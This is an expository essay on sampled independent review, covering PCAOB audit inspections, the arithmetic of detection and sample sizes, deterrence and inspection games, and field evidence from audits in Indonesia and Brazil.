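# Sampled independent review: what keeps occasional outside checks effective

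## What an occasional outside check is meant to do

Sampled independent review is the practice of having outsiders check a chosen part of an organisation's work instead of all of it. Tax offices, nuclear regulators and scientific journals rely on some version of it, mostly because checking everything properly would take nearly as much work as doing it all again. An independent reviewer is someone who did not do the work and whose pay, career and appointment do not depend on its passing. The review may cover only a few files a year or last half a day on site. Whether it remains useful when it is reduced further depends on its purpose and on some simple arithmetic.

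American financial audit is a well-documented example. A company listed in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts, and a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the accounting firms. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers one of the four largest firms. Inspectors looked at 64 of Deloitte's audits. They picked 48 mainly because they saw a higher risk of error, and drew 12 at random so that the firm could not predict the selection. A "target team" reviewed the other four to look at topics of current concern, such as audit work sent to offshore service centres. The inspectors did not go through the whole of any audit. They examined the auditing of revenue in 51 of the 64 and of inventory in 22.

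The reviewers concluded that Deloitte had signed its opinion without enough supporting evidence in three audits, all among the 48 selected based on risk. In its audit of a consumer staples company, Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to calculate some of the revenue, and its sample for testing one business unit's revenue was too small. None of the three companies had restated its accounts as a result of the findings.

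Deloitte's true fault rate could be higher or lower than the roughly 5% that 3 out of 64 gives, and the PCAOB warns that its selection is not a representative sample. Selecting audits by risk should push the figure above the firm's true rate, while reading only parts of each audit pushes it below. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* also makes clear that inspectors do not aim to find every deficiency in the audits they open.

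### Four purposes and a simple model

An inspection like this has four purposes, and people who disagree about whether inspectors do enough often have different ones in mind. First, inspectors find faults in the files they open. Second, auditors take more care when they know an inspector might open a file. This extra care extends to the many files that nobody reviews, an effect called deterrence. Third, the results give investors and the regulator some estimate of how common faults are. Fourth, a finding puts pressure on the firm to fix the audit or the habits that produced it. A regime's checking power is the faults it detects plus the faults it prevents.

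The arithmetic starts from one fault in one piece of work. For a reviewer to catch it, someone must select the work for review, and the reviewer must then notice the fault. Write *r* for the chance of selection, which in a random draw is simply the review rate (the share of items that reviewers look at). Write *s* for reviewer sensitivity, the probability that a reviewer notices a fault in an item that he or she reviews. Then:

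chance of catching the fault = *r* × *s*

If inspectors open one file in ten and notice 60% of the faults in the files they open, a given fault has a 6% chance of being found.

When reviewers read only part of an item, *r* is the chance of picking the item times the chance of picking the faulty part. In the Deloitte inspection, inspectors could have found a weakness in inventory auditing in at most 22 of the 64 selected audits, about a third, however skilled they were. Some of the audited companies presumably had little inventory, so the real gap in coverage is smaller than these figures suggest.

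Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so there is a limit to how far better reviewers can make up for fewer reviews. If the rate in the example were cut to one file in twenty, even inspectors who missed nothing would catch only 5% of faults, fewer than before. A drop in sensitivity is easier to overlook than a drop in the review rate, because it does not appear in the count of inspections. A regulator that makes all its usual visits while its inspectors' sensitivity falls by half loses as much detection as one that halves its visits.

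Deterrence also depends on the consequence of getting caught. Suppose that skipping a step saves an auditor an amount *g*, and that getting caught means a loss *F* in penalties, rework and reputation. A calculating auditor skips the step when *g* is larger than *r* × *s* × *F*. At a 6% chance of detection, the loss has to be about 17 times the saving to deter this auditor, and at 3% about 33 times. Real people do not calculate like this, and they act on the chance of detection they believe in, which may be far from the true one. The inequality also leaves out honest mistakes, though the prospect of a review may reduce these by making people more careful.

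### What a cut in frequency does to each purpose

If selection is random, halving the number of reviews halves the number of faults found. The loss should be smaller when reviewers select by risk, choosing items that seem likelier to be faulty or to do more harm, because they can drop the least promising reviews first. In 2024 and 2025 together, the PCAOB could have dropped all 24 of the Deloitte audits it picked at random without losing a serious finding. In 2023, however, nine of the 42 audits picked for risk had serious deficiencies, as did three of the 14 chosen at random or for the target team, which is 21% in both groups. The numbers are small, but selecting by risk did no better that year than the alternatives.

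Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the quality of a firm's ordinary audits, and twelve audits is already a small sample. If a tenth of a firm's audits had serious faults, inspectors who missed nothing would still find no serious faults in twelve random picks about 28% of the time, and in six picks about 53% of the time.

Estimates have a second problem that more reviews would not fix, which is that the rate reviewers record is the true fault rate multiplied by the share of faults they catch. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) gives the combined rate of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms as 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) credits the firms for the fall from 2023 to 2024, because they had brought teams back to work together on site,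 trained junior staff more and tightened supervision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspection programme may be under pressure to go easy on the largest firms. The published rates cannot settle that suspicion, because better audits and less thorough inspections would both lower them.

Lost deterrence is the hardest damage to see because it affects work that nobody reviews. It may also come late, since people have to notice a cut in reviews before they respond to it. The law has the PCAOB inspect some firms every year and others only every three years, but I would not rely on comparisons between the two groups to judge the effect of frequency. The firms on the slower cycle have fewer listed clients, and those that belong to global accounting networks are all based abroad. Among firms outside those networks,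 PCAOB staff estimated for 2024 that 52% of the audits they reviewed at yearly inspected firms had serious deficiencies, against 61% at firms on the three-year cycle. Among network members, the rate was 26% on both cycles.

 Measuring deterrence takes an experiment, or at least a change in frequency that has nothing to do with the firm.

Checking only occasionally delays repair. If a bad habit starts at a random time between inspections and lasts until one exposes it, the average wait is *T* × (1/*s* − 1/2), where *T* is the number of years between inspections and *s* is the probability that each one exposes the habit. That is half an interval until the next inspection, plus a full interval for each inspection that misses the habit. With *s* at 0.6, the average wait is 14 months if inspections are yearly and three and a half years if they come every three years. The repair then takes more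 time. The PCAOB allows a firm 12 months to deal with criticisms of its quality-control system, meaning the firm's arrangements for producing sound work and finding its own errors. If the repair satisfies the Board, those criticisms never become public. Inspectors may also check repairs, again by sampling.

### How three fields arrange their checks

In scientific peer review, an editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers in the same field, usually unpaid, who read it and advise on whether to publish. Peer-reviewed journals do this for nearly every paper they publish, so the review rate looks close to 100%. The sampling happens within each paper, because referees judge the argument and the methods as described but seldom open the data or run the code. As a result, *r* is near 1 for an error in the text but near zero for an error in the spreadsheet behind it, even though the whole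 paper counts as reviewed.

Financial auditing uses sampling at two levels. The auditor tests a sample of a client's transactions, along with the controls that should keep the rest accurate. This is first-tier review, a check of the work itself. The PCAOB's inspection of the auditor is second-tier review, a check of how well the first review was done. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed clients, and otherwise at least once every three calendar years, with a few exceptions. In 2024 its staff inspected 171 firms, 14 of them on the yearly cycle, and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Firms have no say in which audits the inspectors choose. The inspectors read the working papers, interview the audit team and notify the firm in writing of any suspected deficiency before they decide what goes into the report.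 They can also refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

Second-tier reviewers, such as PCAOB inspectors, often cannot tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, which is what matters to investors. Inspectors have the papers that the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to its management or books. They can establish that the auditor lacked the evidence to call the accounts right. Second-tier review will therefore catch few accounting errors directly, and most of its value has to come from making auditors more likely to catch errors in the audits that aren't inspected.

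Safety-case regimes, common in hazardous industries such as nuclear power, require the operator to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The regulator then tests parts of it. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sample at every stage of an inspection, on the premise that the operator remains responsible for controlling the hazards. Under ONR's *General Inspection Guide* (2024), an inspector preparing for a visit reads the relevant safety case and picks out the claims about equipment, procedures and people that bear on the inspection. Inspecting a typical licence condition takes about half a day on site, though inspecting a whole system can take several days. Operators usually learn the scope in advance and may suggest changes to it, which the PCAOB does not allow audit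 firms to do. ONR also makes unannounced visits to see the site closer to its normal state.

The safety-case arrangement is useful where inspections are few because the operator must write down its argument for safety whether or not anyone comes to test it.

### Why reviews become infrequent

One reason is money. The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The 2027 budget is $350 million, subject to the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), which would be a fall of about 12% in two years. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*, a board member described the aim as efficiency without harm to the mission of protecting investors. Part of the saving came from board members' pay, with the chair's salary cut by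 52%.

A smaller budget does not necessarily mean fewer reviews. Inspectors reviewed 56 Deloitte audits in 2023 and 64 in 2025, before the cuts took effect. Future reviews are less certain because the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that the number and choice of files will change while a baseline of file reviews stays, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*.

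Reviews can also become less frequent or less thorough without any cut, when the volume of work grows faster than the number of people able to check it, as can happen in AI research. If a journal's submissions double while its pool of referees grows by a fifth, each referee faces two-thirds more papers. The editor can send out fewer papers, which visibly lowers the review rate. More likely, every paper still gets its referees, but they read faster and notice less. The journal can still describe all its papers as peer-reviewed, and the fall in sensitivity will show only if someone measures it.

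## Deciding how many items to check

The chance of catching one particular fault is *r* × *s*, where *r* is the chance that the item is selected and *s* is the chance that the reviewer detects the fault. People choosing a sample size, however, usually start by asking how likely a few reviews are to find any fault at all.

### The chance of finding at least one fault

Suppose that a share *p* of all items is faulty. A reviewer who opens one item at random finds a fault with probability *p* × *s* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the reviews are independent of each other, *n* of them in a row find nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)^*n*. So:

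chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

If 5% of items are faulty and reviewers miss nothing, checking 59 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If reviewers notice only 30% of faults, they need to check 199. A good approximation for a 95% chance is *n* ≈ 3/(*ps*), where *n* is the number of items to check, *p* is the share of items that are faulty, and *s* is the share of faults that reviewers notice. It gives 60 and 200 for these two cases.

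Early reviews add the most to the chance of finding at least one fault. In the example with perfect reviewers, the first 14 reviews give a 51% chance, and cutting the sample from 59 to 30 lowers the chance from 95% to 79%. The same cut reduces the number of faults found by about half, so it does more harm when the checks are meant to find and fix each fault than when they only need to show that something is wrong.

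Vets use the same formula to argue that a herd or a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that absolute proof would mean testing every animal with a test that never errs. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection that they want to be able to rule out, and calculate how likely their programme was to detect infection at that level. The higher the level, the smaller the sample can be. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* sets out a survey plan for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste, which needed only 29 random samples from a population of 5,000 to detect a prevalence of 10%. To detect a prevalence of 1%, the sample would need to be roughly ten times as large. The person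 commissioning a review likewise chooses *p*, the lowest fault rate that they want to be able to detect.

The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. Suppose reviewers notice half of all faults because they always spot one kind and never spot another. If an organisation's faults are all of the second kind, reviewers will find none of them, whether they do 59 reviews or 5,000.

### What a clean sample shows

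Problems can exist even when a sample shows none, though people often read a clean sample as proof that all is well. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons about this mistake and gave them a rule of thumb called the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients suffered a complication, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. The limit is the highest rate at which a run of *n* clean cases would still happen 5% of the time. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

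A perfect reviewer who finds no faults in 60 items can therefore put the upper limit on the fault rate near 5%. For a reviewer who notices only a fraction *s* of the faults, the limit after *n* clean items is about 3/(*ns*), so at a sensitivity of 0.3 the same sample gives a limit of about 16%. Inspectors noticed no serious deficiencies in the 24 Deloitte audits that the PCAOB drew at random in 2024 and 2025. If they missed nothing, and the firm's fault rate was the same in both years, the upper limit is about 12%. If they noticed 60% of the faults, it is about 20%.

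Treating the upper limit as a best guess can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the limit at 1.8%, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, but allowed that it might be worse, would get a limit of 0.11%.

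A high limit isn't always the cautious choice either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper limit for the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using the estimate based on everything the three knew. The "conservative" figure would therefore have made a real illness look less likely.

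Winkler and his co-authors are right that prior knowledge belongs in the calculation, but reviewers should ask where their prior knowledge came from. Ten years of clean reviews are weak evidence about a kind of fault that the same reviewers would have missed each time. How much a clean sample should change an estimate also depends on sensitivity, the share of faults that reviewers notice. Suppose a regulator thinks a firm is equally likely to have no faulty files or to have faults in 5% of them. After 60 clean reviews, the probability of the 5% rate falls from 50% to about 4% if the reviewers notice every fault, but only to 29% if they notice 30% of faults.

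### Small populations, clusters and groups

The formula assumes a large population. In a small one, each clean item a reviewer removes makes the remaining items more likely to be faulty, so fewer reviews are enough. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when 5% of items are faulty, a perfect reviewer must review 57 items out of 1,000, 45 out of 100, or 31 out of 40. The exact chance of missing all *d* faulty items among *N* is the number of ways to pick the *n* reviewed items from the *N* − *d* clean ones, divided by the number of ways to pick *n* items from all *N*.

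A small population requires only a modestly smaller sample than a large one, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 projects gives a fairly good chance of noticing a 5% fault rate, but reviewing 5% of 40 means looking at two and almost certainly seeing nothing wrong. Small populations also limit what weak reviewers can achieve. If two of 40 projects are faulty and reviewers notice 60% of faults, even reviewing all 40 gives only an 84% chance of finding at least one.

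Faults often come in clusters, because one badly trained team makes the same mistake again and again. Ten files from that team then tell the reviewer little more than two would. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ

Here *b* is the number of items checked in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike items in the same cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than items in different clusters to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the sample size by *D* gives the effective sample size. In one of Stevenson's examples, an aid project wants to know how many households still use the stoves it gave them. Surveyors visit all 75 households in each village they select, and ρ is 0.20, so *D* is 15.8. The project has to survey 96 villages, or 7,200 households, to learn about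 as much as it would from 450 households chosen independently.

An inspector who reads ten files at each of six offices faces the same problem on a smaller scale. With ρ at 0.20, the 60 files provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, so if the inspector finds no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is near 14% instead of 5%. Reading one file at each of 60 offices would avoid this loss but require much more travel.

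Clusters do make it easier to follow up a fault once someone finds it. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard ISA 530, an auditor who sees that several errors share a location, product line or period may extend the tests to every item with that feature.

A designer who knows beforehand where fault rates differ can use stratified sampling, dividing the population into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose 80% of items come from experienced teams with a fault rate of 2% and 20% come from new teams with a rate of 30%. The overall rate is 7.6%. A plain random sample of 100 would estimate it with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.65 percentage points. Taking 55 items from the experienced teams and 45 from the new ones, then weighting the results by each group's share of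 the population, lowers the standard error to about 2 points. A plain random sample would need about 170 items to match that. The gain shrinks if the designer's guess about the groups is wrong, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as every group gets some random reviews.

### One disastrous item in a thousand

Everything so far concerns faults that occur at some rate. Suppose instead that exactly one item in 1,000 is disastrous and that reviewers check 50 at random. They have a 5% chance of selecting it, however good they are, and a 3% chance of catching it if they notice 60% of faults. To have a 95% chance of selecting it, they would need to check 950 items. Finding no faults in 50 items provides very little reassurance, since that result is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 6%, or almost 60 disastrous items in the 1,000.

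Stratification helps only if someone can tell which items might be disastrous. Auditors often can, because the ledger shows how large a loss could be. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, auditors sample only from items for which they are willing to accept the risk of sampling. They examine every other item, such as one that could by itself contain an error large enough to matter.

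An unsafe experiment or a fabricated dataset may look just like the harmless items around it. Sampling then offers very little protection against a single disaster, so that protection has to come from something that covers every item, such as an automatic check or a limit on the damage any one item can do.

### How auditors set their samples

Auditors routinely use these calculations to test whether staff apply a control, such as a manager's approval of each payment. Their method, attribute sampling, counts how often the control failed in a sample. Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. Under AS 2315, this might be 5% or less if the auditor has little other evidence about the control, and 10% or more if they have plenty. If the sample contains no failures, the auditor needs 59 items to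 be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, or 29 items to be 95% confident that it is below 10%.

The auditor also needs to estimate the failure rate before choosing a sample size, because a sample sized for zero failures is too small if even one turns up. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% takes 59 items if none fail, but 93 if one does. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor checks 60 items and the tolerable rate is 5%. If none fail, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. If two or more fail, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. Two failures in 60 is a rate of only 3.3%, but the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 10%.

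ISA 530 also requires the auditor to count a selected item as a failure if its paperwork is missing and no other suitable test is available. Otherwise a client could avoid a finding by losing the file.

For amounts of money, auditors can use monetary-unit sampling, which treats every dollar in the ledger as an item. They draw dollars and examine the invoices that contain them, so an invoice's chance of selection grows with its value. Take a ledger of $1.5 million in which the auditor can tolerate a total overstatement of $75,000, or 5%, and expects none. By the rule of three, the auditor needs 60 selections, one for every $25,000. The auditor picks a random starting point in the first $25,000, say the 7,000th dollar, and then takes the 32,000th, the 57,000th and so on. The first six invoices might look like this:

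| Invoice | Recorded value | Running total | Chance of selection | Dollars selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $3,000 | 12% | none |
| B | $42,000 | $45,000 | 100% | 7,000th and 32,000th |
| C | $8,000 | $53,000 | 32% | none |
| D | $20,000 | $73,000 | 80% | 57,000th |
| E | $2,000 | $75,000 | 8% | none |
| F | $25,000 | $100,000 | 100% | 82,000th |

The auditor examines three invoices that make up $87,000 of the first $100,000. Three invoices chosen with equal probability would cover $50,000 on average. If invoice D turns out to be worth $18,000, it is overstated by 10%. D represents a $25,000 interval, so the auditor projects an error of $2,500. The auditor counts an error in B at its actual amount because B was certain to be selected.

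Projecting sample errors to the whole ledger matters because a small error in the sample can mean a large one overall. In an example from AS 2315, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a ledger of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, which project to $60,000. Correcting only the $3,000 would fix a twentieth of the likely overstatement.

Monetary-unit sampling catches overstatements more reliably than understatements. An invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be, and an unrecorded invoice can't appear in any sample drawn from the ledger. To find missing invoices, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents.

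Audit samples are often much smaller than 60 because auditors count other evidence towards the same conclusion. An appendix to AS 2315 combines this evidence by multiplying the risks that each check would miss an error. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% overall risk of missing a large error, the client's own controls would miss such an error half the time, and the auditor's other tests would miss it 30% of the time. The acceptable risk that the sample misses the error is then 0.05/(0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. In the ledger above, this cuts the sample from 60 selections to 22.

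This saving depends on judgments that the sample does not test. If the client's controls are useless, the overall risk is 10% rather than 5%. Multiplying the risks is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a dishonest finance director might defeat several of them at once.

The calculation also leaves out sensitivity. AS 2315 acknowledges that an auditor may examine a misstatement and not recognise it, but the appendix assumes that the firm's quality controls make this risk negligible. If auditors noticed only 60% of the errors in the items they examined, 60 clean selections would rule out an overstatement of about $125,000, not $75,000. The share of errors that real reviewers miss has to be measured, as discussed under the depth of review.

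### From frequency to delay

Many faults, such as a flawed template or a wrong software setting, last until someone finds them. If a reviewer looks in each period with probability *r* and, when looking, notices the fault with probability *s*, the average wait until discovery is 1/(*rs*) periods. When *s* is 0.5, a fault that begins just after a review lasts two years on average if reviews are yearly, but six years if the organisation has a one-in-three chance of being drawn for review each year. A bad template that spoils 20 files a year would therefore spoil an average of 40 files under yearly review and 120 under the random draw.

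A fault that begins at a random time of year waits six months less, which makes the yearly figure consistent with the formula for fixed inspections given earlier. Fixed visits every three years would find such a fault after four and a half years on average, compared with five and a half for the random draw. Random draws therefore take longer to find faults, but they are hard to predict.

Some waits are also much longer than the average. Under the one-in-three draw, reviewers find half of such faults within four years, but about one in twenty survives for more than 16. These figures again assume that each review is an independent chance to notice the fault. A reviewer who has accepted a template once may well accept it again, so the longest waits are probably longer than these figures suggest, and changing the reviewer may shorten them more than adding a visit would.

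### Choosing the number

Detecting a fault with 95% probability takes about 3/(*ps*) random reviews, where *p* is the lowest fault rate worth knowing about and *s* is a realistic estimate of the reviewers' sensitivity. For a fault rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.6, that is about 100 independent reviews. If the items come in clusters, the number must be multiplied by the design effect. If the population is below a few hundred, the exact calculation should be used instead.

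The 95% is a convention, and a designer with a tight budget can compare costs instead. Meletis and colleagues describe the best programme as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected cost of a missed infection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an organisation has this 5% fault rate, failing to discover it would cost $1 million, and a review costs $2,000. Each further review is worth its price up to about the 37th, at which point the chance of detection is 68%. Paying for 100 would be wasteful unless the loss were several times larger.

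Estimating a fault rate usually takes far more items. For a rate near *p* and a margin of error of ±*e*, the sample needs about 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² items, all chosen at random. Stevenson calculates that measuring a rate of about 15% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 545 animals, assuming a perfect test. Halving the margin would take four times as many. Reviewers who miss faults make the estimate too low. Dividing it by their sensitivity, *s*, corrects this but widens the margin. At a sensitivity of 0.6, an observed 15% ± 3 becomes 25% ± 5, and uncertainty about *s* would widen the margin further. An organisation that can do only a dozen reviews a year should not publish a fault rate from them without giving the margin of error, which will be very wide. It can pool several years of reviews if the work has not changed much.

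A guarantee about rare harm requires reviewers to check every item that could cause it, so *n* has to be the number of those items. Money is better spent on checking each of them more than once than on sampling the harmless rest. A single reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.6 misses 40% of the harmful items he or she checks. Three such reviewers together miss about 6% if they work separately and don't share a blind spot.

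## Keeping a deterrent when few items are checked

When reviewers check 5% of items, they can improve the other 95% only through deterrence. The earlier rule, that a calculating auditor cheats when *g* is larger than *r* × *s* × *F*, treated everything a caught auditor loses as one amount. Splitting that loss in two is more useful, because an auditor who is caught usually gives up the gain and also incurs a penalty.

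Let *g* be the gain from cheating if nobody notices, and let *F* now stand for the penalty alone. A cheat keeps *g* with probability 1 − *rs* and pays *F* with probability *rs*, so cheating brings in (1 − *rs*)*g* − *rsF* on average. Honesty brings in nothing and costs nothing. It therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

*r* × *s* × (*g* + *F*) ≥ *g*

Suppose the gain is 1, the penalty is 9 and reviewers notice half of the cheating in the items they open. The review rate must then be at least 20%. If a budget cut brings the rate down to 5%, the penalty must rise to 39 to have the same effect. This table shows the smallest penalty that makes cheating unprofitable, as a multiple of the gain:

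| Review rate | Reviewers notice 50% | Reviewers notice 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7 |
| 20% | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 39 | 79 |
| 1% | 199 | 399 |

Repeated cheating is easier to deter than a single instance. At a review rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.5, a team that cheats on one file has a 2.5% chance of getting caught. If the chances are independent, a team that cheats on 40 files has a 64% chance of getting caught at least once. If reviewers then go back through the team's work and take away the gains from all 40 files, a single penalty of 23 times the gain from one file would make the cheating unprofitable. For a team that cheats only once, the penalty would have to be 39 times the gain.

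### Trading certainty for severity

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) makes the classic economic case for heavy penalties. In his model, an offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 deters as well as a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Inspectors cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest regime would inspect very rarely and punish very harshly. This appeals to anyone who has to cut reviews, but it fails in several ways.

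Penalties are limited by what people have to lose. If the most a junior auditor can lose is 15 times the gain from cheating, and reviews catch half the cheating in the items they check (a sensitivity of 0.5), a review rate below 12.5% won't deter them. A large firm can pay more, but its shareholders may bear the fine instead of the person who cheated.

Officials may also refuse to impose a penalty they consider too harsh. Suppose a regulator raises the penalty from 9 to 39, but officials impose it in only a quarter of proven cases and only take back the gain in the rest. The average penalty in a proven case is then 9.75, so the regulator can cut the review rate only from 20% to about 19% without weakening the deterrent.

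Deterrence can also fail because people misjudge the odds of review. A penalty of 39 at a review rate of 5% is just enough to deter cheating if everyone knows the rate, but someone who thinks it is 2% will still cheat. Such mistakes are hard to correct when reviews are rare, since most people go years without seeing one.

Heavy penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, since nobody chooses to make them. If reviewers wrongly penalise 10% of the honest items they check, honest people also risk a penalty, and the checking rate in the first example has to rise from 20% to about 24%. With a penalty of 39, each wrong decision also harms an innocent person far more.

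### The inspection game

Becker's calculation treats the review rate as fixed, but inspectors also respond to what they expect others to do. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. Melvin Dresher analysed an early version for arms control in 1962. In it, an inspector has only a few inspections to spread over many occasions, and the other side chooses when to cheat. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector can gain by announcing a strategy in advance. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the field in the handbook chapter *Inspection Games* (2002).

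A simple version adds the inspector's costs to the example above. An inspection costs the inspector 1. A violation does 20 of harm if it goes unnoticed and none if caught. If the inspector always looks, the worker complies and the inspections waste money. If the inspector never looks, the worker cheats, and the inspector would do better to start looking. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides choose at random in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

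The inspector checks 20% of the time, which makes cheating and honesty equally profitable for the worker. The worker cheats 10% of the time, because an inspection then prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 of harm on average, which equals the cost of inspecting. A heavier penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the penalty rises from 9 to 39, the inspector cuts the inspection rate from 20% to 5%, and the worker still cheats 10% of the time.

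If the inspector announces a rate slightly above 20% and has to keep to it, a calculating worker always complies. The average loss per item, counting both inspections and harm, falls from 2 to just over 0.2, even though the number of inspections barely changes. The announcement has to be binding because, once everyone complies, inspectors find nothing and their employer will be tempted to stop paying for inspections. A legal minimum, a public draw or a published count of completed reviews makes it harder to back out. The inspector can announce the rate without revealing the timing of each visit.

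Announcing a rate that is too low can backfire, because everyone then knows that cheating is worth the risk. If the budget covers only 5% of items and the penalty is 9, a uniform rate of 5% deters nobody in the model. Announcing a 20% rate for one quarter of the items would deter cheating in that quarter but leave the rest unchecked. In real groups, unlike in the model, some people have more to gain from cheating than others. With a penalty of 9, a 20% rate deters people who would gain up to 1, and a 5% rate still deters those who would gain less than about 0.23. Only field evidence can show how many people would gain an amount between those two.

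### Road audits and municipal lotteries

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of audits on 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. Before construction began, randomly chosen groups of villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other villages kept their usual audit chance of about 4%. To measure theft independently of the auditors, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears without theft.

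In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken estimates the reduction at about 8 percentage points across his different measures. The threat of an audit seems to have caused this reduction, because villages that the auditors had already visited during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for their first visit.

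Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages certain to be audited, so something other than the review rate limited deterrence. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which could not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

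Audits may also have pushed officials towards abuses that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. Olken suspects favouritism, but says officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. He still judged the audits worth their cost.

The effect of raising an audit rate from 4% to 100% is only a limited guide for a regulator choosing between 5% and 10%. Brazil tested a smaller change in 2009, when the federal audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for audit a year later. This raised their annual risk of audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and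 the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing by about 10. They found no evidence that the threat improved health services or kept ineligible people out of a welfare programme.

Brazil's regular audit programme, which began in 2003, selects municipalities at much lower rates. The agency holds a public lottery alongside the national lottery, typically draws about 60 municipalities, and sends 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks. A municipality's chance of selection averages 1.3% per lottery. Over a mayor's term, it ranges from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

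Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to measure the effect of a past audit. Among municipalities that the agency audited between 2006 and 2013, they compared those it had audited before with those it was auditing for the first time. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities. They did not find significantly less mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored food. This is what one would expect if much of the mismanagement was unintentional.

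This comparison measures the effect of having experienced an audit, not of facing a higher review rate. A mayor who knew the odds would have had little reason to behave differently because of a past audit. Brazilian mayors could not know them, because the number of lotteries ranged from one to seven a year, depending on the federal budget. Avis and his co-authors think that mayors estimated the risk from their own audits and those nearby. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, while in those without local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect. An inspector who can do only a few reviews can therefore get more deterrence from each by publicizing it.

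Past audits also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by about 20%. Avis and colleagues modeled how mayors weigh these risks. They estimate that a 10% relative increase in the audit probability would reduce corruption among second-term mayors by 9.3%, and a 10% increase in legal penalties would reduce it by 9.8%. The two effects are nearly equal, which fits Becker's even trade between certainty and severity. However, the model already assumes that mayors weigh risks this way, so the estimates are weak evidence for Becker's view.

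None of these studies measured what happens after a regulator cuts the review rate. But if mayors learn from the audits they hear about, a regulator might see no harm in the first year or two and wrongly conclude that the reviews it cut were unnecessary.

### Random audits of laboratories

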